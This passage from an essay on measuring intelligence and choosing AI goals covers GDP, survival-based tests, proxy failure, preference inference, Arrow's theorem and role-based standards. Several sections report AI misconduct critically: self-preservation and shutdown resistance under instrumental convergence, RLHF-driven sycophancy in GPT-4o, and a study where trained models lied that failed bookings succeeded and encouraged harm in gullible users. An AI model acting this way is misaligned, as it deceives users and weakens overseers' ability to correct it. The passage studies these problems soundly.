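Economists have argued about what economic output measures for much longer than AI researchers have. Simon Kuznets, who led the work on the first official estimates of America's national income, warned Congress in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from them. The estimates left out housework, for instance. Kuznets later wanted to exclude some of what they counted, such as spending on weapons, because he thought it did little to improve people's lives. The government economists who took over the accounts wanted a measure of total production, which was useful for planning a war.

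In 2009 a commission under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi revived Kuznets's side of the argument in a report for the French president. The commission objected to people treating GDP, a measure of market production, as a measure of well-being. A traffic jam, for example, can raise GDP because drivers burn more petrol. The commission didn't want to abolish GDP, but it recommended paying more attention to household income, how evenly people share it, and unpaid work, alongside measures of health, education and the environment.

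Some adjustments to GDP address a measurement problem. For example, statisticians can survey how many hours people spend on housework and estimate what it would cost to hire someone instead. Other adjustments face a specification problem, because surveys can't determine how much more an extra dollar should count for a poor family than for a rich one, or how much pollution is acceptable in exchange for an extra year of life. GDP is still a useful rough guide, since people in rich countries generally live longer and go hungry less often than people in very poor ones.

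In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues similarly object to defining general AI purely by economic value. They point out that OpenAI's definition assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. For example, a grandmother who can settle almost any quarrel isn't paid for it, and a machine with only that skill would score zero on Nilsson's test unless an employer needed a mediator.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who share the objection, also observe that OpenAI's definition is perhaps the most explicit about its values. That is an advantage over a benchmark simply called "intelligence". A business choosing software to prepare price quotes mostly cares about paid work, so a test like GDPval is reasonably close to what it needs. A family choosing a system to keep a lonely grandfather company would need a different test, and the price of companionship wouldn't help much in designing it.

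## Survival as a measure of intelligence

Tests based on paid work need someone to grade the work or pay for it, but survival doesn't. A fox that finds enough food in a hard winter passes even if no one is watching, and the same test applies to a mouse, a company or a robot. Survival is also naturally connected to intelligence, which presumably evolved because it helped animals survive and breed. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports such a connection in the wild, and notes that general intelligence predicts health and survival in people.

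According to *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, researchers largely agree that the purpose of intelligence is adaptation to the environment, and several psychologists said so at a symposium in 1921. Adaptation includes more than survival, such as adjusting to a new job or country, but a creature that can't keep itself alive has clearly failed to adapt. It would also be odd to call a robot highly intelligent if it could prove theorems but always let its battery run down halfway through a proof.

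### Adaptive intelligence

In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) doubts that g, the general factor behind IQ scores, is the best way to define intelligence as adaptation. He proposes **adaptive intelligence**, which depends partly on whether people's thinking and behaviour help their own species and others survive. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to burn coal may have a high IQ and a high income, but if people then burn more coal and do lasting damage to the climate, her invention is poor evidence of adaptive intelligence.

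Sternberg's book *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) predicts that high IQs may benefit people in the short term but will ultimately destroy humanity. That forecast is disputable, but it is puzzling that a species that scores so well on its own tests can do itself so much harm. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence* considers several possible explanations: g may have nothing to do with biological adaptation, something other than intelligence may explain the harm, or g may help individuals adapt but not whole groups.

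The last answer fits many cases. Suppose ten people fish in the same lake. An extra tonne of fish earns one of them $100 today but costs the group $300 in future catches, including $30 of his own. He gains $70 by taking it, while the group loses $200 overall. All ten may therefore be choosing skilfully for themselves even as they empty the lake.

*Neuroenergetics and "General Intelligence"* defends g against Sternberg. It accepts that a culture defines what counts as adapting well, but argues that much the same resources probably help people adapt in any culture. In cultures where verbal and numerical skills matter, g would then be an acceptable estimate of how well someone has adapted. This is a reasonable defence of g as a proxy for one person's success, but it doesn't address whether that success helps the species.

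Measuring adaptive intelligence also requires judgment. An article in Kappan, an education magazine, gives the criterion as what someone has done to make the world a better place. Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *COVID-19 Has Taught Us What Intelligence Really Is* describes a test with open questions, in which markers look for answers that seek a common good, balance people's interests over the short and long term, and use positive ethical values. Two markers could read the same plan for the lake and disagree about how much income the fishermen should give up for their grandchildren. Even using the survival of species as the criterion can't always settle such questions. Wiping out the mosquitoes that carry malaria would help people survive, but it would make several mosquito species extinct.

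### Counting failures in the Survival Game

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what intelligence is. They imagine a **Survival Game** in which members of a species enter a room one at a time and answer a question. A wrong answer is fatal, and the species passes as soon as one member gets it right. The number who die before then is the failure count, and a lower count means higher intelligence. When they test software, a wrong answer only adds to the failure count.

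Suppose a man has forgotten the three-digit code for his bicycle lock. If he tries the 1,000 possible codes in random order, he will fail about 500 times on average before the lock opens. If he remembers the first two digits, only ten codes are left, and he will fail 4.5 times on average.

Some questions are harder than others, so Zhan and colleagues look at the mean of the failure count and at its variance, which shows how widely the count differs between questions. They then sort systems into three levels:

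- **Limited**: the mean and the variance are both infinite.
- **Capable**: the mean is finite, but the variance is infinite.
- **Autonomous**: both are finite, so the system can reliably find answers without supervision.

Trying every possibility, such as every combination of a lock, takes a finite number of attempts, but Zhan and colleagues treat it as infinite because, for most problems, it would take longer than anyone could wait. In practice they measure how quickly high failure counts become rare. If the chance of *x* failures is proportional to 1/*x*^α, they classify a system as Limited when α is 2 or less, Capable when α is above 2 and up to 3, and Autonomous when it is higher. When α is exactly 2, each tenfold range of failure counts, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean grows without limit as higher counts are included.

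Counting failures before success can reveal a difference that accuracy misses. Suppose two systems each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly at the first attempt. On the other ten, the first system needs three more attempts each and the second needs 5,000. They have the same accuracy, but the first averages 0.3 failures per question and the second averages 500. Someone who wants a machine to search for a new drug would care a great deal about that difference.

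### What the systems scored

Each system gives every possible answer a score. Zhan and colleagues counted how many wrong answers scored higher than the right one, rather than having the systems make repeated attempts.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | From Limited to nearly Autonomous, depending on the program |
| Classifying photographs, or finding one that fits a description | Limited |
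| Searching documents | Limited, but close to Capable on the easiest test |
| Recommending products, films or books | Limited, with α below 1 |
| Writing simple programs | Mostly Limited, approaching Capable |
| School arithmetic | Limited, far from Capable |
| Competition mathematics | Approaching Capable |
| Factual questions | Limited |
| Continuing articles and legal texts | Limited |

The levels are less reliable than their definitions suggest. There are only ten digits, so a program can fail at most nine times on one image, and the mean and variance of its failure count are always finite. The level therefore depends on how steeply a few points fall on a graph.

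The language models may have done worse on sums for children than on competition mathematics problems because the two tests were set up differently. A model had to produce the final number on the school problems, but on the competition problems it mostly had to predict the next word of a solution that a person had written, with all the earlier steps in front of it. This explanation is simpler than that of Zhan and colleagues, who take the result as a significant difference between human and artificial intelligence.

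Zhan and colleagues attribute the low scores to a property of human tasks called criticality, meaning that a small change in the question can require a completely different answer. For example, a slight difference in what a suspect did can turn manslaughter into murder. They argue that current systems imitate answers without grasping the principles behind them, so they fail when the question changes slightly. This may well explain some mistakes, but the failure counts can't establish it, because many different processes produce similar patterns.

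### Who decides which answer is correct

Eating a poisonous mushroom can kill an animal without anyone judging its choice, but in the Survival Game someone has to decide which answers are right. Checking thousands of answers would be expensive, so Zhan and colleagues chose one human answer for each question and counted the system's failures before it reached that answer.

For writing, the correct answer was the next word that the human writer had used. If an article says "The weather on Tuesday was dreadful" and a model ranks "cold", "wet" and "mild" above "dreadful", the test counts three failures, although all three words are reasonable. Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of failures before reaching one particular answer is proportional to the number before reaching any good answer, but say they have not verified this. For legal opinions, they used what a judge had written as the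 correct answer, although another judge might have decided the case differently.

Zhan and colleagues call their measure objective because it doesn't treat human ability as the upper limit and researchers can apply it to any task. But someone still has to choose the tasks. They suggest that a generally intelligent system should be Autonomous in at least every basic human task, and people could disagree about which tasks are basic. The failure count is also a loss function that assigns a loss of 1 to every wrong attempt, so it counts a wrong guess at a lock, which wastes a few seconds, the same as a wrong dose of insulin, which can kill.

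### A projection of seventy years

Zhan and colleagues also estimated how large a language model would have to be to reach the Autonomous level. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that α rose with size, roughly along a straight line when they plotted both on logarithmic scales. They then extended the line until α reached 3.

Reaching that level would take about 10^18 parameters for programming, law and mathematics, and about 10^26 for predicting the next word of general internet text. Just loading a model of the larger size would require chips worth about 40 million times Apple's market value in February 2025. If model size started at a trillion parameters and doubled every 18 months, it would reach the first figure in about 30 years and the second in about 70.

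The largest model in the fit had 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the projection to 10^26 parameters is for a model more than a million billion times larger than any in the fit. Small errors in the slope would change the answer enormously. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models fell below the line on several tasks, which would make the projection too optimistic. But newer models also tended to do better than older ones of similar size, which would make it too pessimistic. Part of the difficulty also comes from the writers rather than the models, because even a very intelligent reader could not guess the name of a stranger whom an article is about to mention.

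Progress since early 2025 has been much faster than those dates might suggest. The best score on SWE-bench Pro, the test of software repair, more than tripled in eight months. The ARC-AGI-3 games are closer to the Survival Game because players have to learn by trial and error. In these games, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical person when the harness preserved its reasoning.

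Neither result gives a value for α, so the projection remains untested. But the projection varied only the size of the models, and developers can also improve the training, give a model time to reason, or let it keep notes. Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that human tasks would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" for current technology therefore looks too strong. Their advice to supervise the systems has held up better, since the best system on the Remote Labor Index still failed more than four-fifths of its freelance projects in July 2026.

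### Lasting a long time and choosing well

Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years, and human civilisation for about six thousand. If survival measured intelligence directly, bacteria would rank far above humans. They last because they are numerous, breed quickly and can live almost anywhere. Survival could be counted only when it results from good choices, but an assessor would then need some other way to recognise good choices.

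Luck is another difficulty. Suppose a careful species has a 1 per cent chance of dying out in any century and a careless one has a 2 per cent chance. The careful species will still die out first about one time in three. Watching hundreds of such pairs would mostly solve this measurement problem. Researchers can do that with bacteria in dishes or small firms in a city, but they have only one human history to observe.

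Suppose a nurse stays with her patients during an epidemic, knowing that she may die. If she does die, she scores lower on survival than a colleague who fled. Yet many people would say that the nurse made the better choice, and she may have judged the risk accurately. More data wouldn't resolve this conflict. Counting her patients' survival as well as her own might solve the problem in her case, but it may not help with a prisoner who accepts execution rather than denounce a friend's beliefs, because the prisoner's death may save no one.

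The evolutionary argument for using survival as a measure of intelligence is also weaker than it seems. Hands evolved partly because they helped our ancestors grip branches, but nobody judges pianists by how well they climb. Similarly, intelligence may have evolved because it helped people survive, but they can now use it for things they value more than survival.

### Peacocks, opossums and selfish genes

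Evolution doesn't consistently favour survival. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) compares this inconsistency with how people and institutions go wrong when they rely on proxies. The paper uses "proxy failure" for any growing gap between proxy and goal, including cases where the goal doesn't suffer.

A peahen can't inspect a male's health directly, so she may choose him by his tail. If large tails once went with good health, hens that preferred them had healthier chicks. But once most hens share the preference, a male can gain more by growing a larger tail than by being healthier, and tails may grow until they make it hard to escape from predators. Males with larger tails leave more offspring. The birds aren't cheating intentionally, as Braganza explains in *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?*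 (University of Bonn, 2023).

Newborn opossums have to crawl to their mother's pouch and attach to a teat. In one litter, 18 newborns reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. Speed is a rough proxy for health, but it depends heavily on the forearms. John and colleagues argue that a less healthy newborn with strong forearms can therefore beat one that has grown more evenly.

Some genes spread even though they leave their carriers with fewer young. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its young, so if it has ten, an ordinary copy reaches five on average. If a selfish version reaches 90 per cent of the young but cuts their number to seven, it reaches 6.3 on average, and so it spreads.

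In a commentary published with the paper, the biologist Peter Nonacs objects that the peacock and the opossum aren't examples of proxy failure. He argues that a peahen's real goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible. The tail is an accurate proxy for this, because sons with splendid tails will give her many grandchildren, whereas even healthy sons would attract few mates if their tails were dull. A newborn opossum that wins a teat but dies before breeding has gained nothing, so natural selection should strike the best balance between strong forearms and later health, which is also what the mother needs.

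John and colleagues accept Nonacs's view of the peahen as valid but deny that there is one correct goal. They imagine a second population of peafowl on another island, where predators catch every male with an unusually long tail. Those birds would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average. So a tail that helps each peahen have grandchildren can still harm the population, and might push it towards extinction.

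The disagreement is mostly about what the tail should be a proxy for. It is a good proxy for having grandchildren but may be a terrible one for the health of the population. Better measurements of tails and survival could show how large each effect is, but not which of them should count as success. Another commentator, the philosopher Tuomas Pernu, makes the same point by asking whose desires determine whether something has failed.

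Sweetness evolved as a proxy for energy, and the artificial sweetener aspartame triggers the taste with hardly any calories. That would be a failure for an animal trying not to starve, but it is why someone trying to lose weight would buy aspartame. John and colleagues rightly warn against reducing human goals to biological fitness.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to survive

An agent usually can't achieve its goals if it stops existing. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would therefore tend to protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom later used the term **instrumental convergence** for the wider pattern, in which some things, such as staying in existence, gaining resources and keeping one's present goals, are useful for almost any goal. An agent can pursue them without fearing death or valuing its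 own life.

Survival has some value as a proxy for competence, because an agent that plans well will usually notice threats to its existence and avoid them. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so an agent's survival doesn't show whether its goal is good. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, a superintelligent AI in charge of a paperclip factory turns the whole world into facilities for making paperclips. The AI would easily pass a test of survival, even though the people who built it would die.

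Survival isn't useful for every goal, even for a very capable agent. Suppose an AI system's only aim is for a hospital's patients to recover, and a newer system with the same aim would save seven more of them a year. The old system would serve its own goal best by letting the hospital replace it.

Accepting shutdown can also be right when nobody has a replacement ready. Suppose pharmacists think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is calculating doses wrongly. A day without it would cause one unit of harm through delays, while a day of wrong doses would cause 50. The expected harm from leaving it on for a day is 5 units, so switching it off is the better choice, even though the system is probably working properly. A system that accepted shutdown would score worse on survival than one that hid the fault or copied itself to another computer.

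If developers kept whichever systems stayed in operation longest, they might select for concealment and resistance to shutdown as well as competence. In a hospital, they could instead count how many patients survive under each system's care. That would be a much better test, but it depends on a human decision about whose survival matters.

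## Whose preferences define a better choice

One way to decide which outcomes count is to ask what the people affected prefer. An assistant that plans a family's holiday has chosen well if the family prefers its plan to the alternatives, and an assessor can judge this without a theory of what makes a holiday good. The assessor still has to find out what each person prefers, and decide what to do when the children want the beach and their parents want a museum.

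### What a choice reveals

A **revealed preference** is a preference that an observer infers from what someone chooses. Economists often rely on revealed preferences instead of asking people what they prefer, because people can give any answer without having to pay for it. If a woman chooses a grey coat over another coat at the same price, the observer concludes that she prefers the grey one. If she made enough consistent choices, including choices between gambles, the observer could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to work out her utility function.

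In the 1970s Amartya Sen objected that a choice is hard to interpret without knowing the motive behind it. In an example he used later, a dinner guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two, but takes nothing when it holds one. He likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one. An observer who knows only what he took can't make sense of his choices, because he seems to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple.

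Even a preference that the observer reads correctly may be a bad guide to the better choice. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and that some people want to see others fail. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. A woman who has been poor all her life may ask for very little, and an adviser who gave her only that would overlook how poverty had lowered her expectations.

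Sometimes a person may have no preference for a choice to reveal. For example, a young man can't decide whether to become a nurse or a violinist. If he valued the two careers exactly equally, an extra $100 a year for nurses would lead him to choose nursing, but it probably wouldn't. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people may have no single scale for their values, and that they construct preferences out of reasons and values. If so, an observer who sees him enrol in nursing school would be wrong to conclude that he preferred it all along, because the preference didn't exist until he chose.

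### Losing at chess by mistake or on purpose

A chess player moves his queen to a square where a pawn can take it, and he loses the game. He may have wanted to win and missed the pawn, or he may have seen the pawn and wanted to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to choose between such explanations. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. To prove this, they take a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

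Watching more games can't by itself show what the man wants. If he beats everyone at his club and loses only to his young daughter, he is surely losing to her on purpose. But a player who always wants to win, and who for some reason plays terribly against children, would get exactly the same results. We reject that explanation because it would be a strange way for a mind to work, which is an assumption about planners that we held before the game began. In the proof, the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. Asking the man wouldn't settle the question either, because his answer is more behaviour to interpret, and he might well say he lost by mistake if his daughter were present.

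A formula that AI researchers often use for imperfect choices shows the same difficulty in numbers. It makes better options more likely but not certain. For two options X and Y:

logarithm of the odds of choosing X = *b* × (utility of X − utility of Y)

Here *b* is how reliably the person picks what is better for him. If a smoker buys cigarettes on 19 days out of 20, the odds that he buys are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. Dividing this by *b* gives how much better buying is for him, which is 2.94 units if *b* is 1 but only 0.98 if *b* is 3. If *b* is −1, *not* buying is better by 2.94 units, and he reliably does what he would rather not do. Researchers normally assume that *b* is positive, but many smokers who have tried to quit would say that this assumption is wrong for them.

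### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did. Suppose the shortest full description of the chess player's behaviour takes a million bits. Any planner and reward function that fit him reproduce that behaviour when the planner is run on the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits.

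Several absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, the man has no goals and simply does what he does. In another, he wants exactly what he does at every moment, so he never makes a mistake. A sensible account must also specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number influences how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of a real person would need many details like this, so it would probably be longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but present it as a conjecture.

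They prove that simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. Suppose we start with the correct account of the man, reverse his reward function, and reverse his planner so that it looks for the worst action instead of the best. The two changes cancel out, so the new account predicts the same moves. It needs only two extra minus signs, which add almost no complexity in any ordinary programming language.

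When Armstrong explained the result on the online forum LessWrong, one reader replied that obvious assumptions would be enough. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which they argued was evidence against the theory that they wanted the opposite of what they did. Armstrong answered that such examples rule out some theories but leave many others, and that adding enough examples amounts to writing out the person's values by hand.

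The theorem doesn't show that good assumptions are hard to find. People guess one another's aims well enough to run shops and play bridge. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share **normative assumptions**, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. But those beliefs vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day. An observer who uses them to judge what someone "really" wants is relying partly on the observer's own idea of a sensible life.

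### Approval and flattery

Developers of language models mostly avoid this puzzle by training reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. But people tend to like hearing that they are right, so this training can encourage **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose that users state a false belief, that the model initially agrees with them 30 per cent of the time, and that 60 per cent of raters prefer answers that agree. In the usual statistical model, the difference in reward between the two kinds of answer is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^*k*, where *k* is the optimisation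 pressure. The model then agrees 39 per cent of the time when *k* is 1, 76 per cent when it is 5, and 96 per cent when it is 10.

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten drafts has much the same effect. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the ten will agree with the user, and any draft that does will outscore those that don't. This would happen even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred agreement, because the highest-scoring draft is chosen however small its lead.

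By the same arithmetic, if 60 per cent of raters preferred the correction, a *k* of 10 would reduce agreement with the false belief from 30 per cent to under 1 per cent. A model that rarely agreed with the false belief at the start would also change little under moderate pressure. So whether ratings encourage flattery depends on the raters and on the starting model. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured agreement on a considerable share of prompts.

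OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

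Before the release, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI followed the users' preference, which it later called the wrong decision. The ratings may have reflected quite accurately what people enjoyed at the time, but OpenAI mistakenly assumed that people who enjoyed an answer were also well served by it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how far the two can differ. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 language models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

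In one of the team's two experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

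Nobody outside these conversations judged who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The other experiment found larger effects using invented versions of quarrels in which the forum had blamed the person, but participants only imagined being that person. Both experiments recorded people's intentions rather than their actions. The rise in ratings is more straightforward evidence because developers train on ratings, but the friend who never got an apology could not rate the conversation.

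Averages can also hide harm to a minority. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on approval from simulated users. One model, acting as a booking assistant, learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. Another, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users while giving everyone else sensible advice, even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible. Because the users were language models, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

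### Three voters and a cycle

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that a single default "can't capture every preference". Training on pooled ratings can hide such disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer blunt answers and the other half strongly prefer gentle ones, the reward model gives both kinds the same score, just as it would if no rater had a preference.

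Voting can fail to produce an answer, although it seems a fairer way to combine preferences. Three councillors can fund one project: a clinic (A), a library (B) or a park (C).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | A | B | C |
| Second councillor | B | C | A |
| Third councillor | C | A | B |

Two of the three councillors prefer the clinic to the library, two prefer the library to the park, and two prefer the park to the clinic. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the councillors first vote between the clinic and the library and then put the winner against the park, the park wins. If they start with the library against the park, the clinic wins, and if they start with the park against the clinic, the library wins.

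The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings, and always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
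- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

**Arrow's theorem** is that no rule meets all four conditions.

The proof is simpler for three voters and a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike. By the third condition, the result for any pair of options must then depend only on how many voters prefer each. If two votes beat one, the councillors' rankings give a cycle, and if one vote beats two, they give the same cycle in reverse. The remaining possibility, that a two-to-one split counts as a tie, also fails. Suppose two voters rank the options B, C, A and the third ranks them A, B, C. A then ties with both B and C, so B and C should tie, although all three voters prefer B to C. Arrow's proof is harder because he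 ruled out only a dictator and allowed rules that give some voters more weight than others.

### Giving up one of Arrow's conditions

The theorem shows only that no rule based on rankings succeeds in every case, so groups can still agree in some. Many real disagreements have a structure that lets majority voting work. If three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each prefers settings closer to their own, their votes will never produce a cycle, and 20 will beat any other setting by a majority. But disagreements about what matters in life don't usually fall along a single scale like temperature.

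Giving up the third condition allows points systems. Suppose five people give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If those two then decide that C is worst, their ranking becomes B, A, C. A now wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about which of A and B is better. Weak models can similarly change the order of the leaders on a benchmark. A points system always gives an answer, but people can exploit it by misreporting what they think of an option that has no chance of winning.

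A group could also accept an incomplete ranking, placing one option above another only when nobody objects. This avoids cycles but leaves the three councillors' three projects unranked.

The most useful way out is to ask how strongly people feel. Suppose the councillors score the projects from 0 to 10:

| | Clinic | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second councillor | 0 | 10 | 1 |
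| Third councillor | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 11 |

The library wins easily because two councillors love it. But a utility function has no natural unit, so we can multiply all the third councillor's scores by five without changing her preferences. The totals then become 20, 24 and 51, and the park wins. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when we know how strong each person's preferences are, unless we can also compare one person's utility with another's.

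Comparing the strength of different people's preferences requires an assumption that we can't get from their choices. If we score each person's options from 0 for the least preferred to 10 for the most, a man who mildly likes parks counts as much as a woman whose child needs the clinic. Measuring preferences by what each person would pay gives the rich more influence. We could instead assume that people with similar bodies and lives feel similar things. This is how we know that one man's broken leg is worse than another's stubbed toe, but it helps less in comparing one person's love of parks with another's love of books.

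Gabriel cites impossibility results like Arrow's among the obstacles to setting AI's goals by combining people's preferences. These results are serious obstacles for methods that use only rankings. A group that accepts some comparisons between people can avoid them, but it must still choose a rule, such as picking the option with the highest total score or the one with the best result for whoever does worst. With the third councillor's larger scores, the park wins under the first rule and the library wins under the second.

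### What people would want if they knew more

Some of these disagreements might disappear if people were better informed. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's **coherent extrapolated volition**. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A system that followed Fred's extrapolated wishes would give him box B, as a helpful friend would. The proposal also allows for moral progress, whereas a society that had tied its machines to its wishes in 1700 might have kept slavery.

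Fred's case is easy because he wants the diamond and is wrong only about the boxes. It is harder to say what a devout man would want if he had read a thousand books that made him lose his faith. He might have corrected a mistake, or he might have become someone whose wishes shouldn't bind the man he was, so someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. Gabriel, following David Hume, adds that full information and good reasoning are compatible with cruel goals, a point close to the orthogonality thesis.

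Some philosophers think that reason rules out certain goals, such as spending a lifetime counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals it requires. It is also unknown how far people's wishes would converge. Where they didn't, the proposal would either give no guidance or need a voting rule.

### Fair ways to disagree

Gabriel thinks reasonable people will go on holding different values, and that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument. Building that theory into powerful machines would therefore mean imposing it on people who don't accept it. He discusses three ways that people who disagree might fairly choose principles for AI.

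The first is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. One person may oppose torture because life is sacred, and another because the state has no authority to inflict it. But the most widely shared principles give the least guidance. A ban on violence has broad support but doesn't tell a system which goals to pursue, while a right to health care offers more guidance and has less support. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they agreed on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed over what those words meant.

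Another procedure comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst off. The second suggestion is less certain, because the economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind the veil would have an equal chance of being anyone and so would choose whatever gave the highest average welfare.

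People could also discuss the principles and vote on them. This respects what they actually think, but a majority may vote to mistreat a minority, and Arrow's theorem applies to votes about principles too.

All three procedures assume that people are free and equal, a value that some people reject. They still improve on choosing a moral theory directly, because many people who would never agree on a theory can agree that each of them should have a say.

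### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging AI systems by standards that suit their social role, and want the people affected to negotiate those standards. A good accountant, for example, follows the standards of the profession and doesn't hide a client's income from the tax office, even if the client wants that. A system that teaches children would have different standards from one that sells cars, so there would be no need to combine everyone's preferences into one overall goal.

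This explains what was wrong with the GPT-4o update better than any count of preferences could. An adviser who tells people whatever they want to hear is a bad adviser, even if they enjoy it. Devout and secular users can agree on that even if they agree on little else. OpenAI's written guidelines already set a standard for the role by discouraging sycophancy, but the company had no test for sycophancy before the release, and ratings helped shape the model.

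The main difficulty is that the accepted standards for a role can be bad. For centuries people expected a good wife to obey her husband, and criticising that standard requires appealing to something outside the role. The role of general-purpose assistant is also new and very broad, so it has few settled standards. Negotiation is meant to solve both problems, but the parties must first decide who takes part and what happens if they can't agree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that if large companies alone define what advanced AI should be, whose values win will depend on who has power.

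### Better on any reasonable values

People who disagree about values can still agree about many choices. Fred's friend made the better choice by giving him the box with the diamond in it. The booking assistant that lied left its user without a ticket, which is bad whether the user was travelling to a wedding or a business meeting. Gabriel notes that most people agree a good life includes things such as health, safety and the company of others, even though they rank them differently. A system that does better than another on all of these is better however they are weighted, as was the bail algorithm that made fewer errors of both kinds.

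The word "reasonable" excludes some people. An official who wanted to jail as many innocent people as possible would deny that fewer needless detentions are an improvement. Setting his view aside is a value judgement, though nearly everyone would make it.

How much this kind of agreement settles depends on the options. If someone proposed a smaller clinic on a worse site at twice the price, all three councillors would prefer the original clinic, but they might still not know whether to build that clinic, the library or the park.

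## Ways to limit the damage from imperfect measures

If the three councillors judge the clinic they have chosen by how many patients it sees each week, its doctors will have a reason to shorten appointments. The councillors could stop rewarding that number once it has served its purpose, replace it, add other measures, reward it less strongly or keep it secret. Each method depends on extra information and can fail when that information is missing or wrong.

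### Stopping before the target falls

Karwowski and colleagues found that in simulated worlds, the true reward sometimes rose and then fell as the agent pursued a proxy. The designer can't see the true reward, but may know roughly how far the proxy can differ from it. The researchers used that knowledge to derive a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy.

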